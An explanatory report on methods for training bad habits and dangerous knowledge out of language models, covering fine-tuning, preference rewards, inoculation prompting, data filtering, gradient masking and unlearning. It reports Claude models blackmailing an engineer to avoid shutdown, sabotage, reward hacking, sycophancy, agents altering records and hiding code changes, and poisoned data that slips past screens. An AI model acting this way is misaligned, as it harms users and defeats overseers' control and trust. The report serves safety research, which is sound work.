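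The update passed OpenAI's standard tests of behavior and did well in an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. The good A/B result is not very surprising, since the test measured thumbs-up ratings, among other things, and the update had trained the model to earn them. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy. It went with the users' numbers over the testers' impressions, a decision it has since called wrong.

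The problem was clear by Sunday, April 27, and OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a rollback that took about 24 hours. OpenAI then promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems such as deception or unreliability block a launch, even when the A/B results look good.

OpenAI could undo this update because it had a recent version of the model without the problem. The goblins, however, had built up over several releases and had got into the fine-tuning data, so reverting to a version without them would probably have meant losing months of other improvements. In that situation a company has to train the habit out, and there are several standard ways to try.

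### Examples of better answers

The most direct method is to fine-tune the model on examples of the behavior the company wants. Anthropic tried this on a problem it calls agentic misalignment, which appears when a model acts on its own with tools such as email. In one test, Claude models received fictional information that an engineer was about to shut them down and was having an affair. They sometimes responded by blackmailing the engineer.

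In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in three tests, which covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. The average rate was 22%. The researchers generated similar scenarios, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model behaved well, and trained on those. The rate fell only to 15%, even though every example showed the right behavior in a situation much like the tests.

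The researchers got much better results by changing how they generated the examples. They added an instruction, such as one asking the model to think carefully about its role and be open about its uncertainty, then deleted it before training. The model behaved well in both sets of examples, but it explained its reasons more often in the new set. Training on the new set lowered the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of the same kind lowered it to about 1%.

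A quite different dataset worked as well as the larger one with about 1/28 as much text. In its examples, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model only gives advice. Most of the benefit came from a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a document about the model's values and character. Without that step, the rate was 19%.

Unlike the goblins, the blackmail did not come from a faulty reward, as far as Anthropic could tell. Kutasov and colleagues mainly blame a gap in the safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of chat without tools. They think that in an unfamiliar setting, the model fell back on patterns from pretraining, including science fiction about AIs that turn on people. Misbehavior was considerably more common when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which supports this explanation. In a separate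 experiment, training on documents about the constitution, together with stories about AIs that behave well, reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%.

### Rewards from preferences and from written rules

Examples cover only the situations somebody thought to write down. Reinforcement learning can cover more because the model produces its own answers and the company needs only a way to score them. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and a second model learns to predict which answer people would prefer. Its predictions serve as the reward. A company can also write rules and have a model score each answer against them, which makes it easier to see what the reward encourages.

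Anthropic's November 2025 study of reward hacking suggests that preference training can remove misbehavior in some settings but not others. Reward hacking means getting credit for a task by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, for example by making a program pass its tests without solving the problem. Models that learn to do this can start to misbehave in unrelated ways, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic then gave such models safety training with human feedback. The misalignment disappeared in tests that resembled chat, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the models acted as agents.

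Anthropic has some evidence that training a model in more varied settings helps remove bad habits. Kutasov and colleagues took ordinary chat exercises with harmful requests and added tool descriptions and more complicated system prompts. The tools didn't help with the requests, and the users' messages stayed the same. Even so, the model improved somewhat faster on tests for blackmail and sabotage than with the original exercises.

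### Reasoning from a written policy

A reward based on rules scores a model's answers, but the model may never see the rules. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced a method that teaches a model the text of the safety policy and trains it to reason about that policy before answering. OpenAI used the method on its o-series, the company's first reasoning models.

Engineers start with a prompt from a known category, such as privacy, and attach the policy for that category. A reasoning model then writes out its reasoning and an answer, and a second model, also given the policy, discards unsafe answers. The engineers remove the policy from the prompts and fine-tune the model on the remaining examples, so that it learns to recall the relevant rules without being given them. They then train it further with reinforcement learning.

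Recent figures that isolate how much this method improves safety are hard to find. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) studied the unsafe behavior that remains after training. They trained six small open-weight models, with up to 14 billion parameters, on reasoning from other models. The trained models still gave some unsafe answers, often after what looked like proper reasoning about safety. The researchers also sampled eight answers to each harmful prompt. Many of the prompts that had produced an unsafe answer the first time produced safe ones more than half the time.

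The activations behind the unsafe answers were also closer to those of the original model, before the safety training, than the activations behind safe answers were. The researchers therefore picked whichever of the eight answers had activations that differed most from the original model's. On average, this reduced successful attacks by 28% to 35% across three benchmarks, with some loss of accuracy on mathematics and general knowledge. The reduction comes from the extra sampling, so it doesn't measure the effect of deliberative alignment. The result does suggest that the training suppressed the original model's tendencies without removing them. It is unknown whether this is also true of OpenAI's much larger models.

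### From refusals to safe completions

For years, safety training mostly taught models when to refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) shows why OpenAI became dissatisfied with this. The researchers asked o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, for the battery, wiring and current needed to set off a firework compound from a distance. The model answered in full when the question read like an engineering exercise but refused when it began "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance", although both asked for the same information. It had learned to judge the user's apparent intent, which the user can easily disguise.

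Safe completion training scores the answer instead. One reward model gives it a safety score, s, between 0 and 1, based on the written policy. Another gives it a helpfulness score, h, also between 0 and 1. The reward is the product:

r = h · s.

Suppose a full set of bomb-making instructions scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety. Multiplying the scores gives a reward of 0. A general explanation that leaves out the dangerous details might score 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.6. If the scores were added instead, the bomb instructions would get the same reward as a perfectly safe but useless answer. But multiplying also gives a completely unhelpful refusal a reward of 0, the same as a dangerous answer. OpenAI addresses this by counting a clear explanation of the refusal, or a safe alternative, as help.

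OpenAI used safe-completion training in GPT-5. On about 9,000 safety-related prompts taken from ChatGPT, the reasoning version of GPT-5 gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use requests and 10 on malicious ones. Those two models differ in many other ways, so Yuan and colleagues also trained two smaller models that differed only in the safety method. Human reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% for the model trained to refuse. The difference in helpfulness was larger, with reviewers preferring the safe-completion model 53% of the time and the other model 30%.

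The remaining failures were also milder. Among unsafe answers to biology prompts, 14.7% of GPT-5's carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The method did slightly worse than refusals on openly malicious requests, at least in the smaller pair of models. That seems a reasonable tradeoff, because a bare refusal doesn't help the many people who ask sensitive questions for good reasons. But the method suppresses dangerous information rather than removing it, since a model that leaves the dangerous numbers out of its answer may well still be able to produce them.

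### Asking for the bad behavior during training

Sometimes the same training examples contain both a behavior the company wants the model to learn and one it doesn't. In inoculation prompting, the company adds an instruction that asks for the unwanted behavior during training, then leaves it out when people use the model. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with mathematics problems whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained on these would normally pick up both traits. The researchers put "You always speak in Spanish" in the system prompt of every training example. When they removed that prompt after training, the model answered new questions in English, often still in capitals.

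The researchers suggest this works because training changes a model more when an example is surprising. The usual training rule pushes up the score of the correct next token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gave it. Suppose a model gives the first Spanish word a probability of 1%, so the push is 0.99. If the instruction to speak Spanish raises the probability to 95%, the push falls to 0.05, about a twentieth as much. The model then has little left to learn about speaking Spanish, while the capitals are still surprising. This explanation fits the finding that the instruction has to describe the unwanted trait, and that irrelevant instructions had little effect.

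The same method also works on emergent misalignment. In earlier research, a model trained to write insecure code without warning the user also began to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice. Tan and colleagues trained a model on the same kind of code with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant", and the wider misbehavior almost disappeared, although the model still wrote insecure code.

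Anthropic tested inoculation in its study of reward hacking, using a prompt that told the model such exploits were allowed. Dubiński and colleagues report that this reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%, and that Anthropic said it had started using the technique to train Claude. Inoculation is therefore one of the few recently published methods with a documented use in a commercial model. The reduction was in how far the misbehavior spread, so a model could still exploit scoring flaws as often as before.

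One risk is that the instruction will later trigger the bad habit. Dubiński and colleagues tested this on GPT-4.1, using training data in which 90 answers matched facts about Hitler's life and about 3,000 others were harmless. Without inoculation, the trained model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the same unusual formatting as those 90 answers. The researchers then retrained with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". With no system prompt at test time, most of the inoculated models almost never claimed to be Hitler. With the inoculation prompt, they did so nearly 100% of the time. Some also did so after the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters". A differently worded inoculation prompt worked much better, and only prompts with very similar wording made the models claim to be Hitler.

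Anthropic's training is probably less exposed to this because it used reinforcement learning, so the model learned from its own answers, and because it included the model's reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues approximated both conditions in simpler experiments, with models trained to give wrong answers to trivia questions. When GPT-4.1 learned from its own answers instead of another model's, its rate of misaligned responses under the inoculation prompt fell from 21.6% to 11.6%. Including reasoning reduced the rate in DeepSeek-V3.1 from 18.4% to 3.1%. However, most of that drop also occurred when the researchers deleted the reasoning but kept its markers, and nobody has fully explained why.

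### Retraining another company's model

A company can also retrain another company's model to remove a bad habit. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its open-weight reasoning model R1 in January 2025. R1 refused many questions about subjects censored in China, or answered them with the government's position. In February, the AI search company Perplexity released a retrained version called R1 1776.

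Perplexity used ordinary fine-tuning with carefully chosen data. Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship* relays the company's steps: experts identified about 300 censored topics, and Perplexity built a classifier to recognize them and used it to help collect 40,000 training prompts. The Decoder notes that Perplexity didn't disclose the sources of the new answers, which matters because a model retrained to be unbiased will take on whatever slant those answers have.

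Perplexity's page for R1 1776 on the model-sharing site Hugging Face describes a test set of more than 1,000 sensitive questions in several languages, with answers graded by people and language models. The company reported that the model was fully "uncensored" and did as well as the original at mathematics and reasoning.

*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 70-billion-parameter version refused some politically sensitive topics only when it was quantized. Operators often quantize a model, which means storing each weight with less precision, to save memory and computing time. A copy stored at 8 bits per weight refused ten groups of these topics, none of which the model refused at its normal 16 bits. When asked to explain Tiananmen Square in 1989, the 8-bit copy gave the kind of refusal DeepSeek's model gives.

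A Perplexity engineer confirmed to the researchers that the company's paid service had been running the quantized model, while its own tests had used the unquantized one. Perplexity had fixed this by April 8, 2025. Quantization rounds a model's weights, which can't teach it Chinese censorship, so the tendency to refuse must have survived the retraining in some form. DeepSeek's training had been just as superficial, since its model could describe the Tiananmen protests in detail once researchers got it past the refusal.

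### Fixes that hold only in familiar settings

Perplexity mistakenly tested a different version of the model from the one it was running. Even when a company tests the right version, it can ask the wrong questions. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on bad examples, applied a common remedy, and then asked general questions such as how to make money quickly. They then repeated the questions with a cue that resembled the bad training data. When that data was insecure code, the cue was usually an instruction to format the answer as Python code.

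| How the model was trained | Misaligned answers without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o on insecure code, no remedy | 20% | 65% |
| GPT-4o on 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o on insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | near zero | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1 on insecure code requested for teaching | near zero | 7.1% |

(The figures with no remedy come from the original research on emergent misalignment, and the cue in the last row was a mention of preparing class materials.)

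Mixing harmless chat into the insecure code made the model look almost perfectly safe in the standard test, but about one answer in five was still misaligned when the cue was present. Training on harmless chat afterward worked far better, reducing the rate with the cue to 0.41%. These are small experiments with deliberately bad data, and a company's training differs in many ways. Still, companies mix data from many sources, and a few bad examples could easily get in.

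The cues are hard to guess without knowing what the bad data looked like. In another experiment, models trained on harmless recipes mixed with poisonous fish recipes gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions, but one model gave some when the same questions mentioned fishing or the maritime industry. The goblin habit was easier to test for because once OpenAI suspected the Nerdy personality, it could measure the habit with that prompt and without it.

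Anthropic ran into a similar limit with blackmail. It trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 directly on scenarios like those in its tests, and the blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. But Kutasov and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in situations unlike those scenarios, far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, whose training used the broader methods. They now advise against training on the test itself for a problem this general, because doing so makes the test unreliable as a warning sign and leaves much of the problem in place. They still think it makes sense for a narrow fault, such as one particular jailbreak.

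The broader methods have limits too. Later research on Anthropic's alignment blog describes the progress on blackmail, but also describes AI agents in simulated workplaces that altered records, hid a code change and mislabeled a transcript, which the blackmail tests had never measured.

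## Can a model be kept from learning dangerous material in the first place?

Training can hide a behavior while leaving it in the weights, as Perplexity found with its retrained DeepSeek model. Data filtering avoids this by removing the material before the model learns from it. Unlearning researchers try to imitate a model trained without the unwanted material, which is in effect what filtering produces, so "removal" describes filtering better than it describes anything companies do to a finished model. The hard part is identifying which documents to filter out.

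### Building a filter

A pretraining collection can hold hundreds of millions of documents, too many for people to read or for a large language model to check cheaply. The most detailed public description of a pretraining filter is in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a project of the research group EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute. The researchers wanted a model that knew little about the biology relevant to weapons.

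EleutherAI first screened its pretraining documents by keyword, according to *Deep Ignorance*, the group's own summary of the work. A language model extracted about 6,000 key terms from 24,453 documents on risky biology. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stayed in the training data with no further checks. About 92% of the pretraining documents passed this screen.

The documents that the keyword screen caught went to a classifier, a small language model that the researchers had trained on about 198,000 labeled documents to distinguish risky biology from ordinary biology and other text. The classifier estimated the probability that each document was risky, and the filter removed those above a chosen threshold. Because the classifier didn't have to read the other documents, it used just 0.83% as much compute as training the model. The filtering run took about a day and a half on 80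 GPUs.

The threshold determines which mistakes the filter makes. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, give this classifier's precision as 44% at a recall of 98%. At those rates, filtering a collection with 1,000 risky documents would remove 980 of them and leave 20, while also removing about 1,250 harmless documents.

Removing documents leaves less training data, which would make a comparison with an unfiltered model unfair. O'Brien and colleagues compensated by training the filtered models on some of the remaining text twice. They haven't released the documents they removed because the material could be dangerous.

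### What a filtered model doesn't know

O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. One model got unfiltered data. The strong filter removed everything the keyword screen caught, without using the classifier. In the final training phase, which used more instructional and specialized text, it removed 9.36% of the documents. The weak filter differed only in that phase, where it used the classifier and removed 4.96%.

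The researchers tested the models on the biology section of WMDP (the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), which has multiple-choice questions about knowledge that is harmless in itself but close to what a weapon-maker would need. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on this test, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the researchers dropped the items that three other models could answer without seeing the question. They also made a harder version, in which the model never sees the options together and they measure the probability it assigns to each one.

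On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice version, they did worse than the unfiltered model but gave more correct answers, whether from knowledge or guessing, than models treated with circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a trained model's activations on harmful topics. Filtering did not appear to lower scores on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

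Filtering held up better than earlier safeguards when the researchers tried to put the knowledge back. They trained the filtered models on up to 305 million tokens of risky biology across 10,000 steps, and the models still performed poorly on the biology tests. Earlier safeguards had failed within a few hundred steps. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text was enough to undo circuit breaking, but it left the filtered models as ignorant of the risky biology as before.

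That isn't a huge amount of training, as O'Brien and colleagues admit. Each attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs, and anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run several thousand more. They think getting good data may be a bigger obstacle for an attacker, because the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. That is plausible, though nobody has measured how good an attacker's data would need to be.

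An easier way around the filter is to put the missing information in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 biology questions, and the filtered models did well on them when the prompt included a paper's abstract containing the answer. Circuit breaking blocked this, so the two methods worked better together, but none of the defenses held when the researchers combined further training with an abstract in the prompt. A filter therefore offers less protection when the model can search the web. If the material is that easy to find, though, an attacker may not need the model to find it. A company that keeps its weights private could even use this weakness by giving vetted scientists a database of sensitive papers and denying it to everyone else.

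Filtering seems to work much less well on habits. O'Brien and colleagues cite other research in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to attack after safety training than models whose training data included such text. They suspect that specialized facts come from a small number of documents, whereas a tendency to be rude or to comply with harmful requests doesn't depend on precise knowledge and can emerge from almost any text. If so, filtering would work reasonably well against virology protocols but poorly against flattery. It could still help with a narrow verbal habit that engineers can search for, such as the creature words OpenAI removed from its fine-tuning data.

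The researchers also had Claude rewrite the risky documents with false information and added these versions to the training data. This didn't improve on filtering, and further training on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because the models learned how to guess from text that merely sounded like biology.

### The filters that companies describe

Anthropic published its own experiment in the same month, August 2025. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) compares six ways of detecting text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, from matching a list of names to prompting Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written rules. Sonnet did best on artificial test documents, but running it on all the pretraining data would have cost too much. The researchers instead used a much smaller model, trained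 on labeled examples, that had done almost as well.

They also tried having Sonnet check whatever the smaller model flagged. A model trained on the data filtered this way scored slightly higher on the weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data. It seems that a filter can do very well on its own test set without reducing the model's dangerous knowledge. The researchers suggest that real documents may differ too much from the artificial ones they had used to compare classifiers.

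Using the small classifier alone, they trained pairs of models from scratch, one with filtering and one without, and replaced the removed documents with others from a larger pool. Filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Anthropic describes this as a 33% reduction, since random guessing scores 25% and the filter removed a third of the margin above that:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.33.

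Scores in general knowledge, science and code didn't fall significantly. But the unfiltered model scored barely better than guessing on dangerous knowledge, so it had little to lose. A change of 2.9 points is also hard to interpret on a test where choosing the longest answer can raise the score by more than 20 points. The experiment shows that filtering was practical and did no obvious damage, but it is much weaker evidence of how a filter would affect a model capable enough to be dangerous. Chen and colleagues also left attacks that use further training to future work, while O'Brien and colleagues spent most of their effort on them.

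*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that OpenAI filtered the pretraining data for gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025. OpenAI reused filters it had built for GPT-4o to screen for harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge. It also cut the amount of text from several biology datasets roughly in half.

Even with the filter, biology was the risk area in which the larger model was most capable, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The model might have known considerably more without the filter, but OpenAI's account includes no comparison with an unfiltered version, so outsiders can't tell. The company also found that two Chinese open-weight models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, had already reached a similar level on biosecurity tests. An attacker who couldn't get the information they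 needed from gpt-oss could have downloaded one of those instead.

O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that several leading developers had mentioned filtering their pretraining data for harmful content, but none had explained precisely what they removed, how much, or how they checked that it worked. The developers of more recent open-weight models, including Amazon's Ergo, Mistral's Large 4 and the latest Kimi models, don't appear to have published more detail. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier under the Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2025) reports that Nova Premier, an earlier Amazon model, scored in the normal range for leading models on 1,681 WMDP questions, which test for dangerous knowledge in biology and chemistry. Those scores give no sign that the model knew unusually little about these subjects, and running such tests doesn't mean Amazon tried to remove the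 knowledge.

### Confining a topic to weights that can be deleted

A filter that works on whole documents must keep or discard all of a page that mixes useful medicine with something dangerous. One answer is to filter smaller pieces. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removed individual tokens, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. For models with 1.8 billion parameters, learning medicine then took about 7,000 times as much compute, and the effect was stronger in larger models.

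Another answer is to let the model learn the subject, but only in a part of the network that the developer can delete afterward. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to do this. In ordinary training, each example produces a gradient, a list of numbers that sets how far and in which direction to move each weight. Gradient routing multiplies parts of that calculation by a mask. Where the mask is 1, learning proceeds as usual, and where it is 0, the example has no effect. A developer can use masks to confine what the model learns from virology text to a few chosen neurons.

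Routing a topic to chosen neurons also tends to capture related material that the developer hasn't labeled, which gives it most of its advantage over filtering. Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 303 million parameters and routed a single word, "California", to one position in its activations. Afterward, that position was also associated with Oregon, Sacramento and Los Angeles, although they hadn't routed those words there. They call this absorption and explain that once the chosen neurons can help predict a topic, they also reduce the model's errors on unlabeled text about it, so there is less training pressure on the rest of the network to learn it.

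Their largest test used a model with 700 million parameters. They routed 20 words and word fragments, such as "virus" and "PCR", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers, then deleted those neurons. The deletion badly damaged the whole model, slightly more on general text than on virology. Brief training on general text repaired most of the damage. The researchers then tried to restore the virology by training on two documents about it. Afterward, the model's loss (its average error in predicting the next token) was still 0.182 higher than before the deletion on risky biology, but only 0.032 higher on general text. This means the model gave the correct token about 17% less probability on biology and about 3% less on general text. The method weakened the model's knowledge of virology, but much of it remained.

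Shilov and colleagues, several of them at Anthropic or in its fellowship program, improved the method in December 2025 and called the result selective gradient masking. It reserves a small part of every layer for the unwanted topic and treats each training example according to its label. If the unwanted topic is biology, the rules are:

| Label on the example | Weights the model uses to process it | Weights that change |
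|---|---|---|
| Biology | All | Only the reserved ones |
| Not biology | All except the reserved ones | All except the reserved ones |
| Unlabeled | All | All |

The rule for non-biology text trains the model to work without the reserved weights, so deleting them later does less harm. The rule for unlabeled text allows absorption.

To measure how well absorption works, the researchers trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted topic. They deliberately left a fifth of the Spanish unlabeled, about 144 million tokens. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, or 0.7% of the unlabeled amount. With a filter instead, the model would have learned from all the unlabeled Spanish. The leak was smaller in larger models, at least between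 8 million and 64 million parameters.

A more realistic test used a model with 254 million parameters and text from Wikipedia, 3.7% of which was about biology. The labels came from Wikipedia's own classifier. At the same performance on other subjects, selective gradient masking removed more biology knowledge than filtering did, even when a strict filter also discarded medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The method needed 5% to 6% more compute to reach the same general ability.

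The masked model was also slow to relearn the biology. It needed 350 steps of further training, the same as with the strict filter and slightly more than the 325 with a filter for biology alone. A model treated with RMU, a well-known unlearning method applied after training, needed only 50. Masking therefore resists relearning about as well as filtering does, and its main advantages over filtering are that it tolerates bad labels and preserves more knowledge of neighboring subjects.

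These models are tiny by commercial standards and were too small to test for dangerous skills, so the researchers could measure only how well the models predicted text. If the method worked at full scale, it would suit a company like Anthropic, which already sells one model with two sets of safeguards. A single training run would produce a version with knowledge of biology for vetted scientists and, once that knowledge was deleted, a version for everyone else. A jailbreak couldn't recover the deleted knowledge, although, as with filtering, a user could still paste the information into the prompt.

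### Holding back a skill as models improve

There is one clear case of a company trying to lower a single capability while training a model it later released. In its April 2026 announcement of Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic wrote that it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cybersecurity skills. The announcement doesn't explain the method or how much it reduced those skills. Opus 4.7 was less capable at cybersecurity than Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, but it was also less capable in general. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 with classifiers that block high-risk requests, so it evidently didn't want to rely on training alone.

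With the next models, Anthropic took the simpler approach of not training them on cybersecurity tasks, but they still improved at them. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 did somewhat better than Opus 4.7 on most cybersecurity tests without safeguards, and about the same with safeguards. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes the July announcement of Opus 5, in which the company said the model had improved substantially at cybersecurity simply by becoming more capable in general. Opus 5 came close to Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities but remained well behind at turning them into working attacks.

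The overlap between useful and dangerous skills is probably the most serious limit on keeping a model ignorant. A programmer who can fix a subtle bug can often find one to exploit, and a model can hardly be good at fixing bugs but hopeless at exploiting them. Biology has a similar problem, and in Anthropic's filtering experiment an overly aggressive filter mainly hurt the model's performance in harmless chemistry and biology. The gap in Opus 5's abilities suggests that a company can still hold back the last, most specialized steps, which may carry much of the danger.

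Data filtering and selective gradient masking also require a company to decide, before pretraining begins, what a model shouldn't know. If testers discover a dangerous skill in the finished model, a better filter helps only the next model, unless the company pays to repeat the whole training run. An output classifier can be adjusted in weeks, as Anthropic showed with Fable 5's biology block.

### Harmful examples that pass a screen

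Filters can detect documents about biology because they usually contain the subject's vocabulary. Training examples that change a model's behavior can be harder to filter because they may show no sign of the change they cause. This matters mostly for fine-tuning, where a fairly small dataset can have a large effect.

Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, tested whether training data that makes a model misaligned could get past a screen like those Anthropic uses in production. They asked Claude to write such data for a small research model and let it practice against the screen. After enough attempts it succeeded, mostly by putting the bad behavior into fiction and role-play. The test deliberately favored the attacker, since a real one would rarely have the screen to practice on and Anthropic has other defenses. But fiction is hard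 to ban, because removing every story with a wicked narrator would also remove a good deal of literature.

*Follow the Gradient* (2026) proposes screening training examples by their effect on the model instead of their content. An example's gradient describes how training on it would change the model, and examples that look quite different can have similar gradients. A developer can look for examples whose gradients resemble those of known bad data and remove as many as seems worthwhile.

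Even this may not be enough, because an example's effect can depend on what else is in the dataset. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that adding clean data can make a model pick up a behavior that it doesn't learn from the bad data alone. They told Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with about 8 billion parameters, to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy of the model trained on 5,000 of them never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

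More training on the original 5,000 lists had no such effect, and 20 times as many of them produced German at most 4% of the time. (Models can pick up a trait from seemingly unrelated text written by a copy of themselves, which researchers call subliminal learning. The surprise here is that clean data switched it on.)

Clarke and colleagues think the clean lists resolve an ambiguity. In the bad data, the number task and the name Michael always appear together. Training attributes the German mostly to the task, which is the more prominent of the two, and an ordinary chat doesn't involve continuing lists of numbers, so no German appears. The clean lists have the same task without the trait, which leaves only the name to explain it. They describe this with a simple formula for L, the share of the trait that the model shows when a prompt contains the name:

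L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)).

n_p is the number of poisoned examples, n_c is the number of clean ones, and q, between 0 and 1, is how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c represent the model's resistance to changing the task and the name, respectively, and c is much larger. With the researchers' values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is about 0.03 for 5,000 poisoned examples alone and rises to about 0.76 when 100,000 closely matching clean examples are added. The researchers chose these constants for illustration, so the match with the observed 72% isn't strong evidence for the formula. The formula also can't explain why a second model, Gemma, learned German from enough poisoned data alone.

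The effect also occurs with a more worrying trait. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen on examples of reward hacking, each with an inoculation prompt that asked for it. Under that prompt, the trained model gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time, compared with 4.3% before training. When only 20% of the examples were reward hacking and the rest were the model's own harmless answers under a normal prompt, the rate under the inoculation prompt rose to 15.7%, while the rate under the normal prompt stayed at 4.5%. A company that uses inoculation prompting could easily end up with a similar mixture, since it would naturally attach the inoculation prompt only to the bad examples.

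All of these results come from small models and purpose-built datasets, and the researchers haven't tested pretraining. Clean data also has to resemble the bad data to have much effect. Mathematics problems, for instance, didn't increase the misalignment at all. Still, companies often buy or generate data in batches, and a natural way to check a batch is to examine it, or train a small model on it, on its own. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing features that identify where each batch came from, such as a distinctive template, before mixing the batches, so that a model can't use them as triggers, but they haven't yet tested whether that works.

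## How do published unlearning methods work, and do they remove what they target?

Unlearning methods try to change a model that already exists, which data filtering can't do. They usually train the model briefly on a forget set and use a retain set to protect everything else.

### Gradient ascent, NPO and RMU

The simplest method, gradient ascent, runs ordinary training in reverse. Training normally makes the text in the training data more probable. Gradient ascent makes the text in the forget set less probable, by adjusting the weights to lower

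L_GA = E[log π_θ(y | x)].

Here x is a prompt from the forget set, y is the answer the model should unlearn, and π_θ(y | x) is the probability that a model with weights θ assigns to y given x. E is the average over the forget set.

The trouble is that a logarithm has no lower limit. However improbable the answer already is, training can lower the loss further by making it more improbable still, and the changes to the weights soon damage everything else the model does. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a review of the field, explain that researchers therefore often add a term for the retain set:

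L = L_forget + λ · L_retain.

L_retain can be the ordinary training loss on the retain set, in which case researchers call the method gradient difference. It can also measure how far the model's predictions on that set have moved from the original model's. The constant λ sets the weight of L_retain.

Negative preference optimization, or NPO, puts a floor under the forgetting term. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) adapted it from preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. NPO drops the better answers and treats everything in the forget set as a worse one. Its loss is

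L_NPO = (2/β) · E[log(1 + r^β)], where r = π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x).

π_ref is the original model's probability for the same answer, so r starts at 1 and falls as the model forgets. β is a positive constant. As r approaches 0, the loss also approaches 0 and can go no lower.

For example, suppose the original model gives the correct answer to a question a probability of 80%, and β is 1. The last column of this table shows how strongly NPO pushes the probability down relative to gradient ascent. Differentiating the loss gives this relative strength as 2r^β / (1 + r^β).

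| Probability of the answer | r | Gradient ascent loss | NPO loss | NPO's push relative to gradient ascent's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1 | −0.22 | 1.39 | 1 |
| 8% | 0.1 | −2.53 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| 0.8% | 0.01 | −4.83 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Gradient ascent and negative preference optimization (NPO) start with identical updates. By the time the answer's probability has fallen to 0.8%, NPO barely pushes it lower, while gradient ascent's objective still improves as much from the next tenfold drop as it did from the first. If β is very small, the weight NPO applies to the gradient stays close to 1 throughout, and NPO behaves like gradient ascent.

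Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, changes the model's activations instead of targeting its answers directly. It lowers

L_RMU = E_forget[Σ_t ‖h(t) − c·u‖²] + α · E_retain[Σ_t ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²].

h(t) is the list of activations at a chosen layer when the model processes token t, and h₀(t) is what the original model computed there. u is a random vector, picked once and then kept fixed, and c sets its length. The double bars measure the distance between two lists of numbers. The first term therefore drives the activations on forget text toward the same meaningless vector, whatever the text says. The second holds the activations on retain text in place, and α sets how strictly.

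After RMU, the later layers receive noise in place of the dangerous content. But the model has to detect the topic before it can scramble it, so some knowledge of the topic must survive in the earlier layers. Ren and colleagues therefore class RMU as a method intended to suppress knowledge, and gradient ascent and NPO as methods intended to remove it, though methods may not work as intended.

### What the standard tests measure

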